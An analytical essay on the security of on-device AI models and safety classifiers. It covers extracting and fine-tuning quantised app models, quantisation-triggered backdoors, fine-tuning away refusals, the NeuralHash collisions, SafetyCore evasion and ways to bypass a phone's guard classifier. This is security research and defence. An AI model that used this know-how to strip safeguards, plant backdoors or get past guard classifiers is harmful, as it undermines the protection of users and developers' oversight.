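A guard classifier suits a TEE better than an assistant does, because it can be small enough to fit. Hiding the guard's weights doesn't prevent users from bypassing it. To prevent that, the TEE would also have to hold back the assistant's answer until the guard classifies it as safe. Split inference suits this check because the answer already has to pass through the TEE.

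But the attacks on ArrowCloak and the other schemes all assume an owner who watches the graphics chip without interfering. An owner who wants to defeat the guard could make the chip return false results, and the TEE would then calculate the guard's score from wrong numbers. Two older designs defend against this. Slalom verifies the chip's work, and SOTER checks it by mixing in calculations that the chip can't recognise as tests. Schemes that only hide weights don't protect against false results, so a developer can't assume that a guard with secret weights is also hard to manipulate.

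All of these designs also assume that the TEE keeps its data secret, but attackers have sometimes managed to extract it. A side-channel attack works out protected data from indirect signals, such as patterns in memory traffic. Zhou and colleagues cite HyperTheft (2024), which recovered model weights from networks shielded by a TEE, and CipherSteal (2025), which recovered users' inputs to such networks. They also cite DeepSteal (2022), which extracted weights by disturbing a computer's memory chips. Both Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their tests, so the results for split inference describe only what leaks when the TEE works perfectly.

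That assumption is more doubtful on a phone than in a guarded data centre, because the attacker has physical access to the hardware. The developer also can't fix a weakness in the processor by updating the app, and would have to wait for the hardware's makers to fix it, as Riot Games did with the motherboard flaw.

Delivery of the model is another weak point. In Amulet, the developer's server sends the decryption key only after attestation confirms that the recipient is a genuine TEE. An attacker with a leaked attestation key could make ordinary software pass as a TEE, as owners of modified Android phones have done to pass Google's checks. The server would then send the key to her software, and she could decrypt the original weights without undoing any disguise.

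## Experiments on altering and reusing quantised models

Someone who copies a model from a phone gets the rounded weights, usually in a file made only for running the model. She can use the copy as it is, much as a paying customer would. The copy is more valuable to her if she can also retrain it for her own product, remove its refusals, or plant a hidden behaviour and pass the result on to others.

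### What quantisation takes away

Quantisation removes precision for good, but customers use the same rounded model, so the developer must have judged it good enough to ship.

Converting a model for a phone also often removes the operations needed to train it. During training, software calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how the model's error would change if the weight were slightly larger, and then adjusts the weight slightly to reduce the error. TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models in Android apps, leaves out this calculation because an app that only runs a model doesn't need it. Storing weights as integers also prevents small adjustments. With the earlier example's scale of 0.05, the integer 7 stands for 0.35 and 8 for 0.40, so a weight can't increase by the 0.002 that training might require.

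Neither obstacle is hard to get around. An attacker can store the rounded weights as ordinary decimals, so that training can change a weight from 0.35 to 0.352. The file also describes the network's layers and how they connect, so she can rebuild the network in software that does calculate gradients.

### Rebuilding a trainable copy

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues measured how often models extracted from apps could be converted into versions with gradients. The team, which also built ModelObfuscator, searched 173,905 apps from Google Play and extracted 244 models. Existing tools converted only 16 of them, while the team's own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6 percent).

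Quantisation caused many of the earlier failures. The older tools added steps to the network, such as turning integers back into decimals, that training software couldn't handle. REOM does such conversions once, in advance, and removes the steps.

All 18 of REOM's failures involved operations that app developers had written themselves or that the software no longer supported. REOM replaces such an operation with a similar standard one if their outputs are close enough on 100 test inputs, which let it convert 6 of the 24 models with such operations. If it had required identical outputs, it would still have converted 220 models, so its success rate hardly depends on this tolerance. A custom operation may therefore stop an automatic tool, although a person could still work out what it does and rewrite it.

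For nine image classifiers, the copies' accuracy was within 1.36 percentage points of the originals'. The largest drop, from 93.12 to 91.76 percent, was in a model that recognises cassava diseases. The copy of a sign-language model was slightly more accurate than its original.

Zhou and colleagues used the gradients to design misleading images, which look normal to a person but make the model give a wrong answer. Earlier attacks used a surrogate model to design such images, and 10.23 percent of the images worked. With REOM, 89.03 percent worked, even though the changes to the images were a hundred times smaller.

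*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes how researchers rebuilt models from apps in a trainable format. After checking that the copies gave the same results as the originals, they trained a hidden behaviour into the copies.

A copied model file lacks the app's code for preparing inputs, and without that code even a perfect copy can give wrong answers. In *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) presented ASTM, a tool that recovers this code together with the model. They ran it on 100 image models from a collection of about 15,000 apps. Half of the reconstructions took 17 seconds or less. In one demonstration, the researchers designed a patterned tablecloth that made an app mistake a knife lying on it for a hot dog.

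Small changes to the input caused serious errors in 56 of the 100 models. The number rose to 78 when the researchers allowed changes twice as large, so the result depends heavily on the size allowed. More than half of the models only applied artistic styles to pictures, where an error does little harm. The test also doesn't give a success rate comparable with REOM's, because the researchers chose the 100 models from the two most common formats. Wu and colleagues judged the copies by how well attacks on them worked and didn't report how much accuracy the copies had lost. The team later published *TIM* (2024), which describes a tool with the same two functions and another test on 100 commercial models.

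The models in these studies were small. The median model in the apps that Wu's team collected was 396 kilobytes. A chat assistant with 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each is nearly 4,000 times as large.

A copy can also help an attacker target a model that never left the company's servers. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) compared 19 pairs of image classifiers, each with a server model and a smaller version for devices. In the worst case, every misleading image designed using the small model also fooled the large one. The risk was lower if the developer had trained the small model for longer or given it a different structure. The researchers' defence reduced the added risk but didn't remove it.

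### Training a 4-bit language model

With a large language model, an attacker doesn't even have to undo the rounding. Dettmers and colleagues showed in *QLoRA* (2023) that she can leave the 4-bit weights as they are and train a small addition to them. For inputs X, the model then computes

X(W + AB),

where W is the fixed matrix of 4-bit weights, and A and B are narrow matrices with higher precision. Only A and B change during training. If W is a 768 × 768 matrix, it has 589,824 weights. With A 8 columns wide and B 8 rows high, the two have 12,288 numbers between them, or about 2 percent as many. Gradients still have to pass through W, but W itself doesn't move, so it doesn't matter that its integers can't take small steps.

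Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and reported that the results matched those of ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. A phone assistant with 3 billion parameters is less than a twentieth of that size, so someone with a gaming PC could probably retrain it. However, a model that depends on rounding as coarse as Apple's 2-bit weights may respond differently to further training.

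Four-bit quantisation therefore removes little of a stolen model's value to a thief. Its value depends more on the alternatives. If the thief can download and fine-tune a free model of similar size and quality, the stolen one is worth only what the developer's private training added.

### Changing a model without training it

TYPHON, an attack published in 2026, avoids training, which needs suitable data and some computing power. According to Huang and colleagues, it rebuilds a model in a form that allows changes and calculates new values for selected weights directly. The changes can make the model less accurate or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, while the model keeps working on ordinary inputs.

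Huang also led the work on TYPHON, so the survey's description of it as the first practical attack of its kind comes from one of its designers. Others had already rewritten weights in deployed models. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* presents an attack that replaces a small part of a network and requires knowing only the network's structure. Physical objects can also trigger the backdoor.

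The watermarking tool *THEMIS*, from the same lead researcher, also calculates new weights without training. Its watermark is a backdoor that the model's owner plants on purpose. Huang and colleagues report that the watermark worked more than 80 percent of the time, but that accuracy on ordinary inputs could fall by up to 12.76 percent when the tool had no labelled data. An attacker with only the app might face a similar loss, which users could notice.

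Ruining a model takes much less precision than steering it. Flipping 14 of the more than 58 million bits in a quantised image classifier reduced its accuracy from 85 percent to 10 percent, no better than guessing. The weakness lay in a few critical parameters that quantised models store at higher precision than the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with 30 billion parameters, changing the signs of two weights reduced accuracy from 78 percent to zero. Ruining a guard classifier might be enough for a device owner who wants to get past it, as long as its errors mostly come out as "allowed".

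A phone's owner has little reason to plant a backdoor on her own device. Backdoors are more useful to a repackager, someone who takes another company's app, alters it and distributes the result. According to the 2025 backdoor study, an app typically exchanges only inputs and outputs with its model and doesn't monitor the steps in between. An altered model that handles ordinary inputs correctly can therefore go unnoticed.

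Repackagers can also hide malicious code among a model's parameters, as *MalModel* showed. The altered app could then run the code to take screenshots or read text messages. The attack worked on 41 percent of the apps with on-device models. In the best case, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.35 percent, and none of the scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal detected the altered apps.

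### Behaviour that appears only after rounding

Quantisation can itself switch on a hidden behaviour. Suppose a guard classifier scores a certain kind of message by adding four weights of 0.074 each, and blocks the message if the total is at least 0.25. At full precision, the total is 0.296 and the guard blocks the message. After quantisation with a scale of 0.05, each weight becomes 0.05, the total drops to 0.20, and the guard allows the message.

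An attacker can arrange for many such roundings to work together. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues (2023), who hid backdoors in models that seemed harmless at full precision. The backdoors became active when standard software for mobile models rounded the weights to 8 bits. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues used a similar attack to make language models misbehave only after quantisation, for example by writing insecure code.

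The attacker in this case is whoever supplied the full-precision model. Developers often start from a public model, test it and then quantise it for phones, so their tests may not cover the version that customers run. Testing the quantised file too takes little extra work and would reveal a general change in behaviour. It could still miss a backdoor, because the testers don't know which input activates it.

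The same gap can arise without an attacker. A safety result measured at 16 bits may not hold at 4, because rounding can move a borderline score across a threshold in either direction.

### Tying a model to its app

MMGuard, the research tool whose hash check came up earlier, tries to prevent copying and altering. To make a copied file useless, it subtracts secret numbers from the weights in some layers, and the app adds them back while the model runs. If a weight is 3 and the secret number is 5, the file contains −2. In *MMGuard*, Hua, Li and Wang show a model that correctly labels a picture of a table and chairs inside its own app but labels it a purse when someone runs the copied file elsewhere.

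The startup delay averaged 449 milliseconds, ranging from 112 for the small image classifier MobileNet to 952 for the much larger ResNet50. The delay occurs once, when the app loads the model. After that, each answer took at most 16 milliseconds longer.

Published success rates for MMGuard differ. Huang and colleagues report in their survey that it could automatically protect 37 of 43 apps (86 percent), while Hua and colleagues report 37 of 58 (64 percent). The total of 58 includes apps whose model files the tool couldn't decode. Huang and colleagues don't mention this cause of failure, so their total of 43 may leave those apps out.

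It is unclear whether MMGuard would work for a chat assistant. The tool hides weights in convolutional layers, which are typical of image models, and its designers list text classification among the tasks it couldn't handle. However, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, includes language models among those MMGuard protects.

A device owner can bypass the hash check because it is part of a program she controls. She can delete the comparison, replace the recorded hash with that of her altered model, or let the check pass and change the weights in memory afterwards. Hua and colleagues suggest storing the secret numbers in protected hardware or on a server, but she could still copy the restored weights from memory.

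The check is more useful against a repackager. If she uses an automatic tool to swap the models in thousands of apps, the protected apps won't run their altered models unless the tool also finds and disables every check. She can find and disable the checks by hand in a single popular app, since she is rewriting the whole package anyway. But she doesn't have the developer's signing key, so she has to use her own. Android won't install the altered app as an update to the genuine one, and the developer's server can use Play Integrity to detect it.

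Those outside checks are harder to defeat because the repackager doesn't control the victim's phone or the developer's server. But they don't protect someone who installs the altered app from an unofficial store, unless the app needs the developer's server to work.

### Safeguards trained into the weights

Developers can also train a safeguard into the model itself, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons. This leaves no separate check to delete, but the device owner can fine-tune the model on examples of the answers it is supposed to withhold. A short training run is often enough to remove ordinary refusals.

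Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024). In their training method, TAR, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model to remove the safeguard, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. A second training goal preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The team reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

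By December, Qi and colleagues had re-examined TAR and an earlier method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that the protection could fail after small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or slightly different training settings. An attacker can try many variations and keep whichever works, so an average over a few runs overstates how well a safeguard resists attack.

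ArrowCloak, the disguise for hidden weights, went through a similar cycle in about a year. The four months between the two papers on TAR include the time it took to write and publish a paper, and nobody was racing to release a working copy, so they aren't directly comparable to the time it took to break Denuvo. The attack itself is an ordinary training run.

Attackers can also reuse their work more easily than game crackers can, because a fine-tuning script written for one language model usually needs few changes to work on another.

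Developers can also remove texts containing dangerous knowledge from the training data, instead of teaching a model to withhold that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

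At 100,000 tokens per book, 300 million tokens would fill about 3,000 books. Even with full access to the weights, someone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to find the right texts and train on them. This puts the defender in a much better position than hiding a key or a check on the attacker's phone.

But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing misuse that doesn't depend on rare knowledge, such as writing abusive messages. And a company that builds its assistant on another developer's public model can't filter the original training data, because that developer has already trained the model on it.

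## Case reports on safety classifiers running on users' devices

Many products add a separate safety check to the safeguards the developer trained into the model. In one well-documented case, outsiders reverse-engineered Apple's NeuralHash, a neural network that Apple shipped for use in such a check. NeuralHash isn't strictly a classifier, because it recognises copies of known pictures instead of judging new ones, but device owners had the same access to it that they would have to a guard classifier.

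### What Apple planned in 2021

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The phone would do the first part of the comparison so that Apple would learn nothing about other photos.

NeuralHash is a perceptual hash. It turns a picture into a 96-bit code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. An ordinary hash, like the one MMGuard uses to check a model file at start-up, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes.

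In its review of the plan's security, Apple (2021) described the process roughly as follows:

1. The phone computes a photo's NeuralHash and compares it with an encrypted database of known hashes. The encryption prevents the phone from learning whether the photo matched.
2. The phone uploads the photo with a voucher, which holds the encrypted result and a small version of the picture.
3. Apple's server can open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches.
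4. The server checks the small versions against the known images again, using a second, different hash.
5. A person looks at them before Apple disables the account and files a report.

The threshold was meant to prevent false accusations. Apple compared 100 million harmless photographs with the database and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and aimed for less than one chance in a trillion of wrongly flagging an account. Suppose someone has 5.7 million photos. At the assumed rate, she can expect 5.7 false matches, and if they are independent of each other, the chance of 30 or more is

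P(X ≥ 30) = Σ e^(−5.7) × 5.7^k / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32 and so on,

or about 0.7 in a trillion. Hardly anyone has that many photos, so a threshold of 30 leaves a wide margin.

Real photos aren't independent, though. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes the researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, who pointed out that a burst of nearly identical shots could produce several false matches at once. The calculation also covers only accidental matches, and someone who can make one harmless picture match on purpose can probably do the same with 30.

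### From release to reconstruction

A version of NeuralHash had been on iPhones for months before the announcement. A developer using the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar found it in iOS 14.3, released on 14 December 2020. Ygvar said it was hidden under obfuscated class names, according to iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021). Ygvar rebuilt the algorithm in Python and published it on 17 August 2021, according to OSnews, or on 18 August, according to the news site Motherboard.

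Hours after Apple's NeuralHash algorithm was reverse-engineered, Cory Cornelius produced a collision, which is two different pictures with the same hash. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reported both results on 18 August. By 8 September, a website was showing pictures of kittens altered to match the hash of a picture of a dog.

The break came 247 days after the release of iOS 14.3 and 13 days after the announcement. The announcement gave people a reason to look for the software, which was no easier to analyse in August than it had been in December. Apple's documents also helped them recognise it. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that Ygvar identified the model partly because its files had the same prefix as those in the documentation.

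Most of the 247 days therefore reflect a lack of public interest, just as some Denuvo games stayed uncracked because few people were trying. The 13 days are a better guide to how long a guard lasts when people know about it and dislike it. Ygvar may have started several days after the announcement, though, so the work may have taken less than 13 days. As with Denuvo, neither figure would show an earlier break that someone kept private.

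### Apple's reply and its critics

Apple told Motherboard that Ygvar had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. Apple also cited the second hash on its server and the human reviewers as safeguards. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected any collisions in the generic version to exist in the final one too, unless Apple redesigned the hash before using it.

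Schneier doubted that the second check was part of the original design, because the original specification didn't mention it. However, Apple described the check in its security review, which MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covered on 13 August, days before the first collision. Apple may have added the check after the first announcement, but not in response to Cornelius's collision.

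How much the second check would have helped depends on the attack. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* distinguishes forgery from evasion. In forgery, an attacker makes a harmless picture match an entry in the database and gets it into someone else's photo library. In evasion, someone changes a prohibited picture until it no longer matches.

Forgery would have been difficult. An attacker would have needed a hash from the secret database and more than 30 matching pictures that could also get past the second hash and the reviewers. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, told Motherboard that the most anyone could do was annoy Apple's staff with junk images until Apple filtered them out.

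The second check offered no protection against evasion, because the server would apply it only to photos that had already matched. If NeuralHash finds 80 of 100 copies of known images and the second hash confirms 72 of those, the two checks together miss 28 copies instead of 20, though they produce fewer false alarms than NeuralHash alone.

A second hash also has to fail on different pictures from the first. If Apple had calculated it from the NeuralHash value, every NeuralHash collision would also have been a collision in the second hash. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, found that CLIP, an OpenAI network that relates pictures to words, could tell colliding pictures apart. That is encouraging, but nobody had designed those pictures to fool CLIP. Apple planned to keep its second hash secret on the server, so an attacker couldn't have tested pictures against a copy.

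Apple couldn't easily hide NeuralHash in the same way, because it had told the public that researchers could inspect the code on the phone and confirm that it looked only for images in the database. Educated Guesswork notes that a serious attempt to conceal the algorithm would have weakened this promise. A company that scans people's photos has to persuade them that it isn't looking for anything else, and anything it discloses also reaches people who want to evade the scan.

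### What stayed on the devices

Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, after strong criticism of its privacy and security risks. The full system therefore never faced real users trying to get around it. NeuralHash itself stayed on Apple's devices, and Apple hasn't disclosed what it is for.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, later extracted the NeuralHash network from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and tested it on pictures that nobody had altered to force a collision. They found collisions and call them the first natural ones for NeuralHash, but Brad Dwyer had reported two in a public image collection in 2021.

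An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first collision, two different pictures with the same hash, after about 2^48 (280 trillion) pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and found the first collision after about 70,000 photographs and 12 collisions in total. They found none among the same number of pictures without people. Faces are harder for NeuralHash, probably because they resemble each other. In the faces' hashes, 30 of the 96 bits had the value 1 less than 35 percent or more than 65 percent of the time, while no bit was that uneven in the hashes of the other pictures.

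The 202,599 faces form about 20.5 billion pairs, so 12 collisions are one per 1.7 billion pairs. If a database held a million such portraits, about one new portrait in 1,700 would falsely match one of them. Apple had assumed one in a million. But these were mostly frontal portraits, which are unusually alike, and nobody outside Apple knows how many entries its database had or what they showed. Apple's own test used the real database and found far fewer errors. The gap suggests that a guard's error rate on one kind of picture may not predict its error rate on another.

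NeuralHash also failed to match about 65 percent of at least 4,629 duplicate or near-duplicate pictures. Accepting hashes that differ by a few bits would find more of them but also produce more false matches. Educated Guesswork quotes Ygvar's observation that devices with different hardware can compute slightly different hashes for the same picture, because small rounding errors add up over more than 200 layers. Similarly, a guard classifier could allow a message on one phone and block it on another if the message's score is close to the threshold.

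Apple reproduced all of the researchers' NeuralHash results and told them it was looking into solutions. It had already replaced the network on Macs around the end of 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that nobody had yet reverse-engineered the new version. If so, its inner workings have stayed private for much longer than the first version's, but people have little reason to analyse it now that the scanning plan is cancelled. The researchers could still run the new version on a Mac without knowing how it worked, and it produced just as many collisions as the first for ordinary faces and far more for blurred ones. Replacing the network hid the weights again but didn't fix this weakness, which anyone could find from the network's outputs alone.

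### Filters that help the phone's owner

SafetyCore, a system service that Google introduced for Android in November 2024, is meant to help the phone's owner, whereas NeuralHash would have reported on the owner. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* explains that the service classifies content on the phone when an app requests it, and doesn't send the content or the results to Google. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity. The owner can tap a picture to remove the blur, according to Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes*.

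In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the classifier and used the copy to design slightly altered pictures that it misclassified. In Google Messages itself, they showed only harmless pictures being blurred. Google does not seem to have replied publicly to the study. In a statement months earlier, quoted in The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025), Google addressed privacy and said that users control SafetyCore.

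The phone's owner doesn't need such an attack, because she can tap the picture to view it. The attack is useful to a stranger who wants to send her an unwanted picture without triggering a warning. He can't change anything on her phone, but he can test altered pictures on his own Android phone, which has the same classifier, until one gets through. The weights are therefore worth protecting in this case.

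Updating the classifier also helps more here than it does for most offline models, because the recipient has no reason to refuse the update. Guyomard and colleagues note that altered pictures may stop working on a new version of the classifier. A sender who relied on the old version then has to start again, but he can extract the new one too, so the underlying weakness remains.

Apple's 2021 plans included a similar filter for children, which mixes the two purposes. It would warn a child who was about to view or send a sexually explicit picture in Messages. If the child was under 13 and a parent had opted in, the phone would also notify the parent if the child viewed or sent the picture after two warnings. The warning helps the child, but some children would want to prevent the notification. Apple argued that false alarms would do limited harm because a parent could check the child's phone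 and see that the picture was innocent.

| Guard | Whom it is meant to protect | Who might attack it | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCore in Google Messages | the phone's owner | a sender | the picture and a copy of the classifier |
| Apple's planned warning for children | the child, with a parent's help | a sender or the child | the picture, or the child's phone |
| NeuralHash as planned | children in the images | the phone's owner | the phone and the photos |
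| Guard on a chat assistant | mostly other people | the phone's owner | the phone, the guard and the assistant |

The last row isn't always right. Parents may install an assistant with a strict classifier for their children, and many adults don't want abusive answers. The same classifier can help one owner and restrict another, and only the restricted owner has a reason to remove it.

### Guards around language models

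Apple (2025) described how other companies' apps can use its on-device language model. An app sends its request through a system interface called the Foundation Models framework, which returns the model's answer. The framework applies built-in guardrails to both the request and the answer, and developers can add checks specific to their product.

This arrangement protects the guard from changes to the app. An attacker who modifies a recipe app that uses Apple's model can remove the app's own checks, but requests still pass through the framework. Removing Apple's guard requires interfering with the operating system or the data it uses, which is harder on a locked phone than editing an app. If a developer instead puts both a model and a guard in the app, an attacker can remove the guard by altering the app alone.

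A guardrail that is separate from the model can also check what the model writes after a developer has modified it. Apple gives developers a toolkit for training small additions to its model, much like the narrow matrices in QLoRA. Such an addition might weaken the refusals that Apple trained into the weights, whether or not the developer intended it.

Apple says it tested the model with people who tried to provoke harmful answers, but its article gives no results for an attacker who controls the operating system. Independent evidence is scarce. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues still list generative AI on devices as a direction for future security research.

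Developers who supply their own language model also need to supply a safety classifier. In 2024, Meta released one small enough for phones, which Fedorov and colleagues describe in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024). It takes up 440 megabytes, about a seventh of the size of the version Meta made it from, and its moderation scores are about as good or better. On an ordinary Android phone's processor, it produces its first token within 2.5 seconds and at least 30 tokens per second after that. Its verdict is very short, so the user mostly notices the initial delay. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, has 12 billion parameters and is too large to replace the small model on most phones.

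Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, so an attacker can download the model and test unlimited messages on her own computer without extracting anything from an app. If a developer uses the model unchanged, encrypting the app's copy doesn't keep it secret. If the developer fine-tunes it on private examples, the public version would predict the app's decisions less accurately, but it would probably still be useful to an attacker because the two models would share most of their training.

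### A verdict of one bit

A 440-megabyte guard outputs a single bit, allowed or not allowed. An attacker who changes that bit bypasses the guard without altering the model file, so neither disguising the weights nor checking the file's hash at start-up would stop her.

Denuvo's approach suggests one way to make the bypass harder. The guard could produce a value that the app needs to decrypt the assistant's answer, rather than a plain yes or no. An attacker couldn't just delete the guard, because the answer would stay unreadable. But if the value were always the same, she could record it while asking a harmless question and reuse it for a forbidden one. The value would therefore have to depend on the answer, and the code that calculates it would still run on her phone. The assistant also has to produce a readable answer before the guard can judge it, so she could look for the answer in memory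 at that point.

Apple's plan for NeuralHash avoided this problem by keeping match results unreadable on the phone, so the owner had no result to alter. Only the server could determine whether a photo had matched, and only after the account passed the threshold. The design still relied on the phone processing the right photo with the right code, which attestation could have helped verify. Apple's plan covered only photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, so owners could avoid scanning by turning that service off.

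An offline chat assistant has to run its safety classifier on the phone, because the phone must decide at once whether to show the answer. For an owner who wants to get past the classifier, the weights are the least convenient place to start. A copy of the weights becomes useful when the verdict takes effect somewhere she can't reach, such as another person's phone or a company's server that uses the same classifier. She then has to find an input that the classifier misjudges, and the copy lets her search for one offline, without leaving a record of failed attempts.

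### What a second check on a server costs

A server-side check is outside the device owner's control, but it can examine only what the phone sends. Apple gave its server as little readable information as it could. Below the threshold, the server couldn't open any vouchers, and phones uploaded some fake ones so that it couldn't count the matches either. Above the threshold, Apple could see only small versions of the matching photos. This privacy kept Apple from detecting evasion, because it couldn't see a picture that the phone failed to match.

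Checking every photo again could catch what the phone's scan missed, but it would leave little point in scanning on the phone. Human review also means that staff see some innocent people's pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Meta, whose system relies on human checks and appeals, had a false-positive rate of 0.12 percent after appeals in 2024. They add that people wrongly flagged by such a system can lose access to their accounts while they wait for a decision.

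Critics of on-device scanning also worry about which pictures a government might add to the list. Apple tried to address this by accepting only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions. It also shipped the database, the network and the threshold inside the operating system, with no separate updates, so that it couldn't secretly target one person. That made the system easier to audit but slower to repair. A new NeuralHash would have had to wait for the next system update, whereas makers of anti-cheat software can replace a detection whenever players connect.

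For a chat assistant, the developer could have the phone send only the answers its guard had blocked to a server to be checked again. This would correct false alarms, but an owner who had bypassed the guard would have no blocked answers to send. Sending a random sample of all conversations would be a better way to detect such owners. If the phone sent 1 percent of conversations, someone who made 100 forbidden requests in separate conversations would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of having at least one sent to the server. However, the developer would also receive 1 percent of other users' private conversations, and an owner could avoid the sampling by blocking the app's connection, unless the assistant was designed not to work without it.
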